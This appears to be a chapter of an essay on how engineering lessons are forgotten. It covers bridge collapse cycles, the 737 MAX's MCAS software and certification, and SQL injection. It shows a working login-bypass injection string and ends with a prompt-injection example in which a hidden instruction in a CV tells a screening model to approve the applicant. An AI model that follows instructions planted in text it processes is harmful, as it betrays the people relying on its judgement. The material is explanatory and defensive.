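Sibly and Walker noticed that the bridge collapses they studied came about thirty years apart, at intervals of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. They suggested that thirty years might be long enough for a "communication gap" to open between one generation of engineers and the next. Petroski developed the idea in an interview reprinted in *Petroski: value of failure* (2015). He said that a career lasts about thirty years and that many organisations have no formal way of passing on what older engineers know. Even where one exists, he added, engineers fresh from their studies may not take it seriously.

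Chance alone would rarely produce such even spacing. If the first and last collapses are fixed 123 years apart and the other three occur at random times between them, four gaps of at least 28 years take up 112 years and leave only 11. The chance that every gap is that long is therefore (11/123)³, or about 1 in 1,400.

That calculation assumes that these were the only five collapses to choose from. Sibly and Walker had 143 accidents, and many of them could perhaps have taken a place in the sequence. Suppose that suitable collapses happen at random, and that someone starts in 1847 and looks for another one 28 to 33 years later, then for another 28 to 33 years after that, until there are five. The chance of success depends heavily on how many collapses count as suitable:

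| Average time between suitable collapses | Chance of finding one in a given six-year window | Chance of finding all four |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 18% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 45% | 4% |
| 5 years | 70% | 24% |
| 2 years | 95% | 82% |

These figures are on the low side, because a searcher who fails can also try a different starting date or a different interval.

Sibly and Walker did search by date for the last case in the sequence. According to Petroski's book *Engineers of Dreams*, quoted in CBS News' *Bridge Inspection And Testing*, they saw that the pattern implied a failure around 1970, looked at incidents from that time and found the box girder failures. They were writing in 1977, so this was not a prediction. Without the box girders, three intervals remain, and the chance of such even spacing rises from 1 in 1,400 to about 1 in 100.

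People who see a cycle in major bridge collapses could have picked a different collapse from about the same time. The New York Review of Books recounts that the Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio collapsed in 1967 and killed 46 people. A metal link in its suspension chain had cracked where inspectors couldn't properly examine it. A reader commenting on cheme_wordsmithy's *Minneapolis Bridge Collapse* (2012), a post on an engineers' forum, objected that the word "major" lets people choose whichever collapses suit the theory. The reader also pointed to three American collapses between 1981 and 1987 that the cycle leaves out, including a hotel walkway in Kansas City that killed 114 people. The comment is anonymous and carries little authority, but the objection is sound.

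The generational explanation also has a problem. Engineers retire and join the profession every year, not all at once every thirty years, so the length of a career doesn't by itself create a cycle. Something has to bring everyone's caution back to the same level at the same time. A collapse might do this, and Petroski argues that engineers become more careful after one and then gradually relax. But the knowledge that mattered at Tacoma dated from Roebling's time, not from the Quebec collapse of 1907, and it took nearly ninety years, or about three professional generations, to disappear from practice.

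Sibly and Walker called the timing "a point for discussion" rather than a serious observation. Many who later repeated the claim were less cautious.

### Petroski's forecasts

In 1993 Petroski extended the sequence and predicted the next failure for about 2000. He thought the most likely candidate was the cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers directly to the deck. Engineers had introduced the modern form in Europe after the Second World War for spans of up to 1,200 feet. By the 1990s they were building spans of nearly 3,000 feet, and the cables had begun to vibrate unexpectedly in the wind, often when it rained. On China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge, cables ten inches thick swung by as much as four feet. Petroski saw a strong resemblance to suspension bridges in the 1930s.

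By 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically. Petroski suggested in American Scientist that the footbridge was the type that had failed instead. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999 because it swayed. London's Millennium Bridge closed for the same reason three days after it opened in June 2000, and did not reopen until February 2002.

The footbridges fit Sibly and Walker's explanation closely. Walkers push down with every step, and designers had allowed for that. Walkers also push slightly to the left with one foot and to the right with the other, so the sideways push repeats half as often as the footsteps. On most earlier footbridges this had made no noticeable difference, but the new bridges happened to sway naturally at about the rate of this sideways push. Once a bridge started moving, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance,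 which put them in time with the bridge and made it sway more. Before the Paris bridge opened, its builders tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat, but the test did not reveal the problem. Crowds had already made larger bridges sway sideways, in Auckland in 1975 and on the Golden Gate in 1987, but footbridge designers generally treated these cases as oddities.

It is less clear whether the two footbridges also fit the cycle. The forecast was of a catastrophic collapse of a cable-stayed bridge, but these bridges were of other types, and they wobbled without falling. Petroski wrote in the AISC article that the London closure "could be interpreted as a major bridge failure", but he also suggested there that the real failure might simply be late.

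Petroski was just as flexible about the Interstate 35W bridge in Minneapolis, which collapsed in August 2007 and killed 13 people. Interviewed straight afterwards for Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*, he said that 2007 "might still be in the range". Investigators later found that the gusset plates, the flat pieces of steel that joined the beams, were too thin. Brady reports that Petroski then argued that the collapse did not belong in the sequence, because undersized plates were not a new type of behaviour. That seems right, since engineers knew how to size such plates and the mistake looks more like a slip. Yet in *"Good Enough" Bridges Aren't Good Enough*, Petroski (2016) again named Minneapolis, alongside Tacoma, as the kind of failure that follows about three decades of success.

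In KCUR's *Engineering For Success By Building on Failure* (2012), he made his last forecast, a "big surprise" in about 2025 to 2030 in a type of bridge that had not failed before. Elsewhere he still considered the cable-stayed bridge the most likely candidate. That period has begun, and it will be hard to say whether the forecast has failed unless people agree beforehand on what would fulfill it.

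There will certainly be collapses to choose from. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes a study of 503 bridge failures in the United States between 1989 and 2000, including partial collapses and badly distorted bridges. Floods and other effects of water caused 53% of them, and design errors only 2.6%. That is still about 13 bridges, or roughly one a year in a single country. *Bridge Failures and Lessons Learnt* (Fish, 2025) gives case studies of six collapses around the world between 2006 and 2022, including the Polcevera viaduct in Genoa, where 43 people died in 2018. Its deck hung from stays, so someone could present it as the cable-stayed failure that Petroski expected, although it came eighteen years later than he expected. But the main suspected cause was corrosion of steel inside the concrete-covered stays, which should rule it out for the same reason as Minneapolis.

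### What remains without the cycle

The thirty-year spacing is probably a coincidence, but Sibly and Walker's explanation can still be right, because the evidence for it comes from the design history of particular bridges and doesn't depend on the dates. Tacoma Narrows supports it well, and so do the footbridges, which were built after the two men wrote. The explanation covers only a small share of bridge failures, since floods, collisions, overloading and decay cause most of them, but it applies to the ones that surprise experts.

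Engineers can also watch for signs other than the passage of time. Petroski's chapter *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) lists the conditions that Sibly found before the collapses he studied: longer spans, more slender structures, more confidence in analysis, and smaller safety margins. Several of these were usually present together, along with warnings that received little attention.

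These signs are better at showing where to look than at predicting a collapse. Cable-stayed bridges had longer spans, more slender decks and plenty of warnings, but the collapse that Petroski expected around 2000 did not come, perhaps partly because engineers took the vibrations seriously. They tied cables together, fitted ridges to break up running rainwater, and added dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers. At Dong Ting Lake, they tried a damper on one cable and fitted dampers to the rest after seeing that cable stay still while those around it swayed. Petroski worried that such fixes would make engineers overconfident while the underlying aerodynamics was still poorly understood. He may yet be right, but the fixes have kept the movement within acceptable limits.

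The faster a field scales up, the sooner it outgrows a method, and thirty years has no special importance. Petroski's *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* concludes that engineers paid least attention to past failures during long periods of rapid technical progress, such as bridge building between the 1840s and the 1930s. Cable-stayed spans took about half a century to grow from 1,200 feet to nearly 3,000. AI developers scale up their systems much faster, so a safety test that works on today's models could stop working while its designers are still in their jobs, and Moisseiff's career suggests that they may not be the first to notice.

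## Aviation software: lessons kept by certification, and the 737 MAX

In the 1930s a bridge designer could leave out Roebling's stays because accepted practice no longer called for them. Airliner manufacturers have less freedom to drop a safeguard. They can't sell a new plane until an authority formally certifies that it meets the required rules, many of which began as findings about a crash. In the United States the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

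### How certification carries a lesson forward

Engineers start with a hazard analysis. They list what each system does and ask what would happen if it stopped working, or if it worked when it shouldn't. They then rate each failure by its effect on the plane and the people in it, and require failures with worse effects to be rarer.

Software doesn't wear out like a pump or a sensor, so engineers can't calculate how often it will fail. Instead they follow DO-178C, a standard from the American aviation body RTCA, which sets more checks for software whose failure would do more harm:

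| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| None | no limit | E | 0 |

Suppose a program moves a control surface if the plane is turning hard and its nose is high. At level C the tests must run every instruction, and one test with both conditions true does that. At level B they must also make the decision come out both true and false, which takes a second test. At level A they must also show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes a third. But these tests don't establish whether the sensor reading is correct or whether moving the surface is a good idea. Engineers settle those matters earlier, when they write the requirements,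 and a separate standard, ARP4754A, covers that work.

DO-178C also requires traceability, which means linking each requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it. An accident might lead to a new requirement. If a programmer who has never heard of the accident deletes the required code twenty years later, a test will fail. The test's link to the requirement will lead her to the reason for the rule only if someone wrote it down there.

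After an accident, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires owners to change planes already in service or the way crews fly them. It can also amend the design rules for future planes. Those amendments may not all apply to a new version of an older plane, because a manufacturer that modifies an approved design may keep some of the rules that applied to the original. Boeing first certified the 737 in 1967, and the 737 MAX, certified in 2017, met a mixture of rules from across those fifty years.

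### How often software causes accidents

Accident statistics usually sort crashes by what happened, such as a loss of control, so they don't give a reliable rate for crashes caused by software. That rate can't be higher than the rate for all causes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, puts the rate for all causes at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years. In the United States, one airline passenger had died in more than ten years.

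In 2008 a Qantas A330 twice pitched nose-down over Western Australia and threw people against the ceiling. One of the three units that supplied its flight data had sent false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Australian investigators found that the flight computers' method of filtering out false readings failed when two bursts came 1.2 seconds apart. They knew of no other such event in about 28 million flight hours.

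The panel's chairman credits certification with a "major role" in the safety record. That is plausible, but most of the panel came from bodies that certify aircraft, and there are no uncertified airliners to compare against. Engines, pilot training, collision warnings and air traffic control also improved over the same decades. Certification probably deserves most credit for software that reliably does what its requirements specify, but the 737 MAX crashed because of what its software requirements specified.

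### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing faced a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided it had no time to design a plane from scratch, so it put larger engines on the 737. The 737 sits low to the ground, so the engines had to go further forward and higher up, where they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. In one steep test turn that the FAA requires, the pilot's control column also became easier to pull instead of resisting smoothly.

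Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, which didn't solve the problem, and then turned to software. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff for the majority of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how MCAS changed. The report's tone is harsh, but it quotes extensively from Boeing's records.

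At first MCAS acted only when the angle of attack and the g-force were both high, as in a tight turn. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. A faulty angle sensor should not have triggered it in level flight, when the g-force is normal. Then test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's managers approved a version that worked at low speeds and normal g-force and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.

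The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. These sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges hit them. The committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or had to be repaired, replaced or adjusted. If the sensor in use wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilot corrected it.

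The 737 MAX's MCAS software pushed the nose down more than twenty times on Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS did the same four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died. The FAA (2020) listed the software's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its preliminary review of the plane's return to service.

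The crew of flight 610 might have survived if they had known what another crew learned the day before. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor, and on the next flight its false readings set off MCAS. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain entered the warning messages in the maintenance log but didn't mention the stabilizer or the switches that cut its power, so the crew of flight 610 took off in the same plane without knowing what had worked.

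### The hazard rating and the four-second pilot

The House committee quoted FAA guidance that the failure of a single component should not cause a catastrophe, though the guidance was written for smaller aeroplanes. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as hazardous at worst, one step below catastrophic, and didn't think that rating made a second sensor necessary. The rating depended on pilots correcting the problem quickly.

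Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could handle. A pilot who took nine and a half seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing already had evidence that pilots could be that slow. In a simulator in November 2012, when MCAS was still limited to 0.6 degrees, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this finding in internal documents for years without giving it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

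The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots. After deliberately causing a fault, a test pilot allows one second for noticing it and waits another three before reacting, to make the test realistic. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traces the three seconds back at least to 1968 guidance on autopilots, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. It found no studies that supported the figures. NASA researchers had found in tests that working airline pilots took much longer, even with faults they were expecting. Manufacturers had nevertheless come to use the test pilots' waiting time as a prediction of how quickly any pilot would react.

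The crews also had more to deal with than Boeing had allowed for. A false angle-of-attack reading caused wrong airspeed and altitude displays and made the control column shake to warn of a stall, which could distract a crew from the moving stabilizer. Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond to a bad sensor came from earlier 737s, on which a bad sensor could not trigger MCAS.

Boeing's safety analysis also made the danger look smaller by multiplying the probability of an MCAS failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the plane would be in the relevant part of its flight range. The failure itself then needed to be only as rare as 1 in 10,000 to meet the required 1 in 10 million. The panel noted that this was not a standard industry approach.

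The other step concerned the analysis of combined failures. For the angle-of-attack sensors, Boeing's engineers considered only the worst combination, in which one sensor was dead and the other was wrong. They had already rated that as catastrophic, so they didn't repeat the analysis after adding MCAS. The analysis therefore never covered one wrong sensor and one working sensor, which is far more likely and is what happened in both crashes.

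When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016, it should have reassessed the system's safety. But it considered high speed the critical case and decided that the change didn't require a new assessment. The panel found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after the version that worked only at high speed. It also found that Boeing kept its assumptions in internal memos, separately from the database that held many of its requirements. An engineer who looked up a requirement might not have seen that it depended on a pilot responding within four seconds.

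### The safer version on the tanker

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker based on the 767. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which cites an Air Force factsheet from March 2019, the tanker's version took data from two angle-of-attack sensors. It could move the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power to lower the nose. A tanker pilot could stop it by pulling back on the control column, whereas a MAX pilot had to recognise a runaway stabilizer and go through a separate procedure.

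Neither the committee nor the international panel found a document showing that Boeing decided to leave out the second sensor. On the MAX, Boeing made MCAS part of the speed trim system, an existing 737 function that already ran on a single channel and could not compare sensors. This is the most likely explanation for the omission. Using both sensors would have meant changing that arrangement, and the hazard rating gave nobody a reason to do it.

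The tanker may even have made the MAX less safe. Boeing's engineers didn't regard MCAS as "new or novel", partly because it was already flying on the tanker. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing offered regulators the tanker's record as sufficient evidence. But that record came from a system with two sensors and limited power, even though the early MAX software used the same high-speed values. Moisseiff made a similar mistake at Tacoma when he copied the shallow deck of the George Washington Bridge without its weight.

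### Who was checking

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Most aviation authorities do the same, since the manufacturer's engineers usually know the plane best. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept approval of the safety documents most relevant to MCAS, but delegated that too in the last few months before certification. In January 2017 it rejected one of these documents because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the plane that March.

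About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification organisation. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Two technical staff covered each Boeing programme, and some were new engineers with little experience of airworthiness. The panel believed that more FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have made the design safer.

A larger office would still have needed to know what to examine. In 2013 Boeing employees met to discuss what to call MCAS. According to the minutes, they warned that presenting it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", and planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. On 30 March 2016, hours after its managers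 had approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot who made the request knew about it.

Boeing denies hiding anything, and points out that it told the FAA about MCAS by name and sometimes described it as new. It also briefed some FAA staff on the wider speed range. But the information was scattered across several documents and groups, and the panel concluded that the FAA's specialists would not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The Indonesian accident report, which the committee quotes, points out that pilots who had never heard of MCAS might mistake its movements for ordinary speed trim, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster.

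The procedure for reviewing modified planes also had a gap. It covered whatever Boeing had changed and whatever those changes affected, but not unchanged parts that affected the changed ones. The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside the review because Boeing hadn't changed them and MCAS didn't affect them, even though they affected MCAS.

### Forgotten or overridden?

The first two of the four questions are easy to answer, because engineers had long known that a critical system shouldn't depend on one part, and the tanker had a working remedy. The answer to the third question, what people knew, differs for each mistake.

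Boeing's engineers had not forgotten the principle against relying on a single sensor. In December 2015 one of them, who was authorised to do certification work for the FAA, asked in an email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016 an engineer asked what would happen if the data were faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that "MCAS shuts down immediately". The colleague evidently knew that bad data should not control the plane and thought the design prevented it, which makes his error closest to a slip. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

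Other engineers noticed the repeated activation but underestimated it. In the same month, a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to correct the plane. One engineer wrote that he didn't think it was a safety issue, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. Participants in a review meeting then noted "no real requirement violation". Checking for requirement violations was a poor test of safety, and their conclusion was also wrong, because Boeing's own requirements prohibited MCAS from interfering with recovery from a dive.

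The four-second assumption is the best example of a forgotten lesson. People remembered the number after they had forgotten its purpose, much as bridge designers kept using methods without knowing where they stopped being valid. The panel saw a similar problem more widely at Boeing, where some engineers it interviewed described their work as meeting individual certification requirements, without necessarily understanding the safety reasons behind them.

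Keeping MCAS out of the pilots' manual was closer to overriding a lesson than forgetting one, because minutes from 2013 show that Boeing employees considered training costs when they decided how to describe the system. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) interprets the case as a whole as normalization of deviance. The parallel with Challenger is imperfect because Boeing made the main decisions before the plane had carried any passengers, so it had no series of damaged but successful flights to reassure it.

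The clearest overridden lesson on the MAX concerned its rudder cable, not its software. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 burst in flight, and the fragments disabled the plane's flight controls. The FAA then strengthened its guidance on protecting controls from engine fragments. In 1997 it told Boeing that the 737's rudder cable ought to have better protection. It did not yet require this, but said it would expect more of future designs. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, objected when Boeing kept the cable arrangement on the MAX. FAA managers overruled them, even though everyone involved knew the lesson and the specialists had put the reason for it in writing.

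The evidence is thin on the fourth question, whether the people who knew had left. The FAA's office was short of experienced engineers, but the panel couldn't establish how many of the office's staff were beginners or whether veterans had recently left. It also didn't establish that an earlier generation at Boeing had understood the rules better. At least one person who understood the danger of a single sensor was still at Boeing and asked about it more than a year before certification, but no one was required to tell the FAA that he had asked.

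## Web security: a known flaw that new programmers keep writing

An authority must approve an airliner's software before the plane can carry passengers, but nobody has to approve a website. In a weekend, a beginner can follow an online guide and launch a site that stores real customers' data. Web security therefore depends much more than aviation safety on what newcomers know. One of the best-known web security flaws is SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers have had more than 25 years to learn about it.

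### How SQL injection works

Most websites keep their information in a database and fetch it with commands in a language called SQL. To check a login, a site might build its command from this template, replacing `$name` and `$password` with whatever the visitor typed:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '$name' AND password = '$password'
```

If Maria types her name and the password tulip, the database receives:

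```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'maria' AND password = 'tulip'
```

The quotation marks show the database where each piece of typed text begins and ends. If it finds a matching user, the site lets her in. (A real site should store passwords in scrambled form, but the flaw is the same.)

Now suppose a visitor types `admin' -- ` as the name and x as the password:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'admin' -- ' AND password = 'x'
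```

The visitor's quotation mark ends the name early. SQL treats anything after two dashes as a comment and ignores it. The database therefore looks for a user called admin without checking the password, and the site logs the visitor in as the administrator. With other inputs, an attacker can copy or change the whole database.

The remedy is a prepared statement, also called a parameterised query:

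```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

The program sends this command first, and the database works out its structure while the question marks are still empty. The program then sends the typed text. The command can't change by then, so the database looks for somebody whose name is literally `admin' -- ` and finds nobody. A question mark can only stand for a value, not a column name, so if visitors can choose which column to sort a table by, the programmer has to check their choice against a fixed list.

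Both versions work when Maria logs in. A programmer who tests the site with ordinary names will see no difference unless one of them, such as O'Brien, contains an apostrophe that causes an error.

### The fix came before the warning

*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), published in the online magazine Phrack on Christmas Day 1998, contains the first known public description of SQL injection. Jeff Forristal wrote it under a pseudonym, and eSecurity Planet interviewed him for *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013). Some programmers already had the remedy, because Java's standard database library had included prepared statements since 1997. Programmers using PHP, a popular language for websites, had to wait until PHP 5 in 2004 for MySQL database functions that supported them.

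Criminals had also been slow to work out how to use the attack broadly, managing it only in the previous year or year and a half, Tom Cross of IBM's security research group said in eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009). Programmers therefore had about ten years between the first warning and the worst attacks, but most didn't use that time. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that few websites had dealt with the risk by the time attacks peaked in about 2010.

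### Fewer flawed websites, more reports

David C writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites because a decade of break-ins led to better defaults and methods. He gives no figures, but two other sources also describe a decline. *Tracking Software Security Topics* (2024) found that public reports of the flaw fell sharply after 2009, in data that ran to 2016. Wenz, who has worked in web security for 25 years, attributes the decline only partly to knowledge of prepared statements in *Awareness for Web Security*. Many programmers no longer write SQL, because their tools write it for them and make the mistake much harder to commit.

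*The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a list that the non-profit group OWASP updates every few years, moved injection from third place to fifth. This fall shows very little about SQL injection, though people often cite the ranking as further evidence of a decline. Since 2021 the injection category has also included cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as a program in another visitor's browser. The category also dropped only because two others moved above it. OWASP's description of SQL injection as "low frequency/high impact" is more useful, since its data came from tests of over 2.8 million applications.

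A second well-known ranking seems to contradict this. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the CWE catalogue of software weaknesses, publishes a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous. SQL injection rose from third in 2024 to second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). That list still appeared to be the latest in late November 2026, since the autumn announcements in MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) don't include a new one.

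OWASP measures the share of tested applications that have a weakness at least once, while MITRE combines the number of public reports of a weakness with their average severity. The number of reports can rise while the share of flawed sites falls. Suppose 10% of 1 million websites have a flaw, and years later 1% of 20 million do. A site picked at random is then a tenth as likely to have the flaw, but the number of flawed sites has doubled from 100,000 to 200,000, so researchers have twice as many to find.

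The reports also cover different software, because they come from CVE, a public register that mostly describes products people can install. A flaw in a company's own website usually gets no entry, while a small program that hardly anyone uses can get several. One 2025 entry in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* concerns the login page of a system for student paperwork. Exploit Intel's *CWE 89* lists others from about the same time in an expense tracker, a news portal, a hospital database and a sales system, most of them small PHP projects. These examples don't show how common such projects are among the reports. But beginners often download projects like these to learn from, so some of the reports may be about the code that newcomers read and write.

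The register has also grown. The 2025 ranking used 39,080 records, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the number for SQL injection rose by almost 1,000 in a year, while most weaknesses were gaining records. Some newer records are worthless. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 records from a single source and found that 54 were AI fabrications that had still reached the US government's official database.

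Attackers seem to use SQL injection less than its second place on MITRE's list suggests. The list links it to only four flaws that criminals had exploited, compared with 20 for a related attack on operating-system commands. SQL injection isn't among the ten weaknesses in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*, which ranks only exploited flaws. MITRE cautions that some kinds of attack are harder to detect than others, so the count may be low partly because defenders miss some SQL injection attacks.

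The flaw has probably become much rarer per website, although the best evidence is the judgement of people who test websites for a living. A single instance can still do enormous damage.

### What did the programmers know?

In 2023 criminals used SQL injection to steal data through MOVEit Transfer, a product for sending large files. The attack affected thousands of organisations. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI responded with a joint alert, summarised in CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*. They criticised manufacturers for still selling products with the flaw after two decades of warnings and effective remedies, and noted that others had considered such flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007.

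The word comes from a MITRE report of that year, which used it for a well-documented mistake that gives attackers an obvious way in and takes no skill to exploit (Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). CISA's review of 2024 and 2025 found that three of today's ten most common weaknesses would have met that standard. It also found that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue of exploited flaws belonged to types that had been in MITRE's top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA blames software companies' culture and their slow adoption of secure design rather than technical difficulty.

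That would mean many of these flaws came from lessons people knew but overrode. A manager who knows about SQL injection may still put off checking an old product for it until after the next release. CISA may well be right about this, but its figures show only which mistakes recur. They would be the same if most of the programmers had never heard of the danger.

They could also result from slips. Suppose a programmer understands SQL injection and writes 999 out of every 1,000 database commands safely. A product with 1,000 such commands still has about a 63% chance of containing at least one that is unsafe, and an attacker needs only one. Large products may also contain code written before their makers adopted prepared statements. For MOVEit, the first two of the four questions have clear answers. The lesson was on record, and the remedy worked. The answer to the third isn't in the alert, so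 MOVEit doesn't prove that programmers forget.

Better records alone are unlikely to solve the problem, whichever explanation is right. MITRE began publishing its catalogue in 2006, after sorting more than 1,500 real flaws into about 290 types. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges that "recurring weaknesses remain".

### Copying the flaw from a tutorial

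The evidence is better on how beginners come to write SQL injection flaws. In *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017) searched Google for six phrases that a learner might use, such as "php search form", and read the first five results for each. Nine of the 30 tutorials contained vulnerable code, six with SQL injection flaws and three with cross-site scripting flaws.

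The researchers then looked for the same code in real projects. Programmers who copy code usually rename things, so an exact text search would have missed most copies. Unruh and colleagues instead turned each flawed passage into a pattern that left out names and wording but kept the order of the operations and the path typed text took to the database. They ran the patterns on 64,415 PHP projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and got 820 matches. Many were harmless, because the patterns matched code whether a value came from a visitor or from a safe source. The researchers checked the matches by hand and found 117 vulnerabilities among them, about 80% of which were SQL injection.

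GitHub users give stars to projects that interest them, and the study used stars to measure popularity. The last column below divides its counts by the number of projects in each group:

| Stars | Projects | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 42,064 | 80 | 1.9 |
| 4–9 | 16,037 | 35 | 2.2 |
| 10 or more | 6,314 | 2 | 0.3 |

The flaw was about equally common in the two less popular groups and much rarer in the most popular one, although that last rate is very rough because it is based on two cases. Unruh and colleagues noticed while reviewing the code that the better-known projects widely used PHP's newer database functions, which support prepared statements. Those projects may have had more experienced programmers, or more people reading and correcting the code, but star counts don't show which.

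These rates also don't measure how common SQL injection was, because the method found only code that closely resembled a handful of tutorials, and a project could have the flaw in some other form. A resemblance doesn't prove copying either, since many matches were only a few lines long and a programmer could have learned the same habit elsewhere. The strongest evidence of copying is eight vulnerabilities that replicated code from one SQL tutorial, which the researchers had found on the first page of Google's results. All eight were in the least popular group.

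A programmer who copied that tutorial learned how to query a database without learning why the query was dangerous. If the programmer didn't know about the danger, this counts as a forgotten lesson under the four questions, but it doesn't match Kletz's account of experienced people leaving and taking their memories with them. Security specialists knew about SQL injection throughout these years and wrote about it constantly, but beginners were reading other things, including some database textbooks that taught the same unsafe code. When a field grows this fast and anyone can join it, most of the people doing the work may never learn something its specialists all know.

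### AI coding tools

Many programmers now ask an AI coding tool for code they would once have looked up in a tutorial. The models behind these tools learned from public code and text that include both unsafe database queries and many explanations of why they are unsafe. A model that writes code vulnerable to SQL injection is therefore unlikely to lack information about the flaw. It is more likely to be imitating common code when the user has asked only for a login page that works.

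An early academic test supports this. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, gave the coding assistant GitHub Copilot 89 programming tasks in which it was easy to write insecure code. About 40% of the resulting 1,689 programs were vulnerable. The researchers also varied the text around one database task. Most changes made little difference, but the existing code mattered a lot. If the file already contained a database query, Copilot tended to write a new one that was safe or unsafe to match. New employees can pick up a workplace's bad habits in much the same way, as Vaughan noted at NASA.

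A later benchmark, *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), tested whole programs instead of short passages. In each of its 392 tasks, a model had to write the part of a web application that runs on the server. The researchers checked whether each program did its job, then attacked the working ones with real exploits. The best model, OpenAI's o1, produced working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average across the models, attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs, so a company that tested only whether its software worked would have accepted insecure programs.

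Neither headline figure is for SQL injection alone, and the tasks were too different for the two figures to show a trend. Both tests also used models far less capable than those programmers use in late 2026, so the results are poor evidence of how often current tools write unsafe code. They are more useful for showing that a safety lesson can appear many times in a model's training data and the model can still fail to apply it. In the terms used for Kletz's cases, the rule and its reason are available, but the skill of recognising when they matter is unreliable.

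AI tools could make the problem larger or smaller than tutorials did. If a popular model tends to write an unsafe query, it may do so for millions of users. But if the model's developer corrects that tendency, all of those users get better code afterwards. Correcting a tutorial doesn't fix the projects that have already copied it or the other tutorials with the same mistake.

### Prompt injection

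Prompt injection works in a similar way. A developer building on a language model usually sends the model instructions and outside text together as one prompt. In David C's example, a recruitment tool uses a model to score a candidate's CV, and the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve the application. If the model follows that instruction, the CV has acted as a command, as the visitor's quotation mark and dashes did in the login form.

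Programmers had known about SQL injection for 24 years when security researchers named prompt injection in 2022. David C thinks it is dangerous to compare the two, even though prompt injection can look like a new cohort repeating an old mistake, because the comparison leads people to expect a fix like the prepared statement.

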